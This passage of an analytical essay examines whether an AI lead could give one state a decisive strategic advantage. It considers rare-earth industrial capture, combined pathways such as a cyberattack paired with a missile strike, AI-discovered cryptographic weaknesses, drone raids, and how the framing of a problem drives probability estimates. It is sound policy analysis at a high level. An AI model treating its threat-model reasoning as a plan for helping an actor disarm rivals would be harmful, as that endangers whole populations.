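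Controlling something that a rival cannot replace seems to matter more than overall size. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for motors, magnets and weapons. In October 2025 it announced strict new controls on exporting them. Within weeks China and the United States agreed a truce in which China suspended the new controls for a year and the United States suspended one of its own export rules. China had gained bargaining power but could not have halted American industry without suffering badly itself.

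CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* likewise describes vulnerabilities that link the two countries. China's industrial policy builds real productive capacity but holds down the market value of its companies, which partly make up for this by raising money in American capital markets. American investors have bet heavily on AI raising productivity. CSIS thinks these links make it harder for either country to produce everything AI needs at home and to establish long-term economic leadership. A leader would first have to end its dependence on its rival, which would probably notice the attempt.

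The other four mechanisms in the CNAS framework could strengthen or weaken a country's advantage. A country whose AI systems everyone used might influence what foreigners read, and might learn early which of them were trying to catch up. It could also use its factories to build the sensors and interceptors for a disarming strike. But if it let AI run its factories and then lost control of the AI, it would lose its advantage too. Mass unemployment, or a struggle over who owned the new wealth, might leave its government too weak or too divided to act.

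Industrial capture does well on two tests. The leader keeps progressing, since the pathway consists largely of its own progress, and governments already restrict exports for much smaller gains. But rivals would have years to subsidise their own industries and build up stocks, although few governments would start a war over market share.

Whether industrial capture qualifies depends on how the definition is worded. If advanced technology required parts that only the leader made, the leader could impose a relative halt and arguably meet the working definition. If the definition also required rivals' strength to stay below a ceiling, industrial capture alone would not meet it when a rival already had a secure deterrent.

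### Pathways that work only in combination

Pimpale's list covers pathways that might be "independently sufficient", though he expects real attacks to combine some of them. The seven named candidates can be combined in 120 ways, 21 of which are pairs. An analyst who tests them one at a time could correctly reject all seven and still miss a pair that works. For example, a cyberattack that blinded a rival's early-warning network for an hour would not stop anybody's research, and a missile strike might fail if the rival saw it coming, but the two together might succeed.

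The categories also overlap. For example, a disarming strike is a goal, and a cyberweapon is one means of achieving it. It may be better to start from the result the leader needs, such as a rival with no usable nuclear weapons or no source of chips, and ask which combinations could bring it about.

### Secret evidence

Outsiders cannot check some of the most important evidence. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explained in July that a full attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. A subtler improvement is harder to verify, and even when a computer has checked the proof, human experts often have to confirm that the theorem states the intended claim. For the December discoveries, the public has neither code nor proof, only statements from two companies and two governments. Those statements are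 fairly good evidence that the weaknesses are real but give little indication of what an attacker could do with them.

Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the leading laboratories hold most of the insight into AI models' strengths and weaknesses. Governments also keep technical secrets. Pruet and colleagues cite GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which discovered public-key cryptography years before anyone described it in the open literature and kept it secret. The statement "no known pathway qualifies" is therefore weaker than it sounds, because a laboratory or government may know of one it has not disclosed. Pruet and colleagues also ask whether AI will reduce how long such secrets last, since a good enough system could rediscover a technical fact independently.

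### Defenders who adapt

A judgement about a pathway also goes out of date. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) says cryptography is developing faster than organisations are used to and that they need to keep pace. If defenders replace half of their remaining vulnerable systems each year, an attacker who needs two years to prepare will find only a quarter of the original targets left, so an analyst who counted today's targets would overestimate the number available by a factor of four.

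Studying a pathway can change whether it works. If governments find a study convincing and defend against the pathway it describes, the pathway may fail because of those defenses, which would not show that the study was wrong.

### Evidence about parts

In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than a hundred small drones into Russia in lorries and used them to destroy or damage strategic bombers at several air bases. The raid is good evidence that cheap drones can surprise part of a nuclear force. It is much weaker evidence that they could disarm a nuclear power, because Russia's missile silos and submarines were never in danger and Ukraine spent about a year and a half preparing this one raid.

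Most evidence about pathways covers only their parts. People can test an interceptor, count software flaws or measure how well a model does research, but nobody has tried to combine such capabilities to halt a great power. Armed forces may be slow to adopt even technology that works. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on "the assimilation process" and less on the technology.

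### Verdicts that differ by actor

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, does not expect criminals to be able to exploit the new cryptographic weaknesses, which he said would remain "the domain of national security". A large intelligence agency might find them useful.

Whether a pathway qualifies also depends on how much time an actor has. A rogue employee who controlled a powerful AI for an afternoon could not build a factory or a missile shield, but might be able to launch a cyberattack or start manipulating people. Industrial capture takes years and is open to a few very large economies at most. Assessing the claim that cyberweapons give a DSA therefore requires knowing who has them, for how long, and against whom.

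### Can anyone foresee the pathway?

The hardest pathways to judge are those nobody has thought of. Pimpale narrows the search with two rules of thumb. First, he expects an early superintelligence to reach known technologies before unimagined ones, because the known ones are easier. He counts a technology as known if people would expect it within 20 to 50 years even without artificial general intelligence. Second, he expects an actor willing to use a DSA to take the first workable one, since rivals may catch up while it waits.

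As evidence that known technologies come first, he cites the novelist H. G. Wells, who described atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* (1914), about 30 years before anyone built one. Wells knew that radium contained a great deal of energy and released it slowly. He reasoned that releasing it quickly would make a terrible weapon, though he did not know how to do it.

People can name a pathway decades before anyone can judge it, as Wells did with the atomic bomb. Nobody in 1914 could have answered Pimpale's questions about the bomb's materials, its breakout time or which countries could build it. Even in 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". At the end of 1938, scientists discovered that uranium atoms could split, and the first bomb exploded less than seven years later. Most of what an analyst needed to know became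 available only in those last few years.

One success is also weak evidence of how often such predictions come true. Wells also wrote about Martian heat rays, an invisible man and a substance that blocks gravity, though he presumably did not mean all of them as forecasts.

Pruet and colleagues, by contrast, note that quantum algorithms for breaking encryption, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and generative AI itself all came as surprises. None of the national security experts they interviewed was confident they could predict how AI would affect international security.

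The cryptographic discoveries of 2026 only partly fit the rule. People seem to be better at predicting what a weapon will do than how it will work. Codebreaking is ancient, and any sensible list of pathways would include it. But nobody had noticed these particular weaknesses until AI found them, so no analyst could have said in advance which systems were at risk.

The rule also assumes that the same tasks are easy for AI as for people. Pruet and colleagues discuss "spiky AI", which has extraordinary abilities in narrow areas. An AI much better at mathematics than at laboratory work might break a cipher before it could design a better drone battery, even if experts had expected the cipher to last for decades.

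The rule about taking the first workable option covers only willing actors, so American restraint in the late 1940s does not refute it. The rule is nearly a truism when the first option is almost certain to succeed, which is the case Pimpale has in mind. With worse odds, waiting can be the better choice. If an attack has a 60% chance of success now and would have a 90% chance in two years, the decision depends on how likely the actor is to lose its opportunity in the meantime. At a 15% risk each year, waiting gives a 65% chance of success (0.9 × 0.85²), so the actor should wait. At 20%, waiting gives only 58%, so it should attack now. A willing government might also wait for a method that killed fewer people.

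The two rules are a sensible guide to which pathways to study first, but they don't justify giving the other pathways a probability of zero.

### How the counting method drives the answer

Two people can look at the same evidence and reach very different totals because they divide up the problem differently. A sceptic might list seven conditions that a DSA has to meet:

- the technology works
- the leader can build enough of it
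- rivals cannot react in time
- it stops all of them
- the leader survives any retaliation
- the leader's own development continues
- its government is willing to act

If each condition has an 80% chance, the chance that all seven hold is 0.8⁷, or 21%.

A believer might instead give each of Pimpale's eight candidates a 5% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is then 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. This is higher than the sceptic's figure, even though the sceptic assigned generous odds to every condition and the believer assigned low odds to every pathway.

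Either could change their estimate just by dividing the list differently. If the sceptic splits one condition into two, each with an 80% chance, their estimate falls to 17%. If the believer counts air, sea and land drones as three separate pathways at 5% each, their estimate rises to 40%.

Both calculations treat the items as independent, and they aren't. A very large lead in AI would make nearly all seven conditions easier to meet. Suppose the lead is equally likely to be large or small, and each condition has a 98% chance of holding if it is large and a 62% chance if it is small. Each condition's overall chance is still 80%, but the chance that all seven hold rises from 21% to 45%.

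The pathways' chances of success are linked, because the same lead would help with most of them and the same missile submarines could deter a leader from using most of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a very large lead, and that each of eight pathways has a 41% chance of working with that lead and a 1% chance without it. Each pathway's overall chance is then 5%, but the chance that at least one works is 17%, compared with 34% if the pathways were independent.

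| Estimate | If independent | With the shared cause above | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven conditions hold, 80% each | 21% | 45% | 0% | 80% |
| At least one of eight pathways works, 5% each | 34% | 17% | 5% | 40% |

The last two columns show that the separate estimates do little to settle how likely a DSA is. If seven conditions each have an 80% probability, a DSA could be anywhere from impossible to quite likely.

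The sceptic can correctly multiply the probabilities of the conditions if they estimate each one on the assumption that all the earlier ones hold. But this assumption is easy to forget partway through a list. For example, someone who has just imagined a leader able to build 100,000 interceptors should raise their estimate of the probability that it could also survive retaliation.

An analyst would do better to begin with the factors the pathways share, mainly the size of the lead, the survival of rivals' nuclear forces and the willingness of the leader's government to act. In the example with eight pathways, the chance that at least one works is 99% if the lead is very large and 8% if it is not. In this case, an analyst would learn more by measuring the lead than by studying any single weapon.
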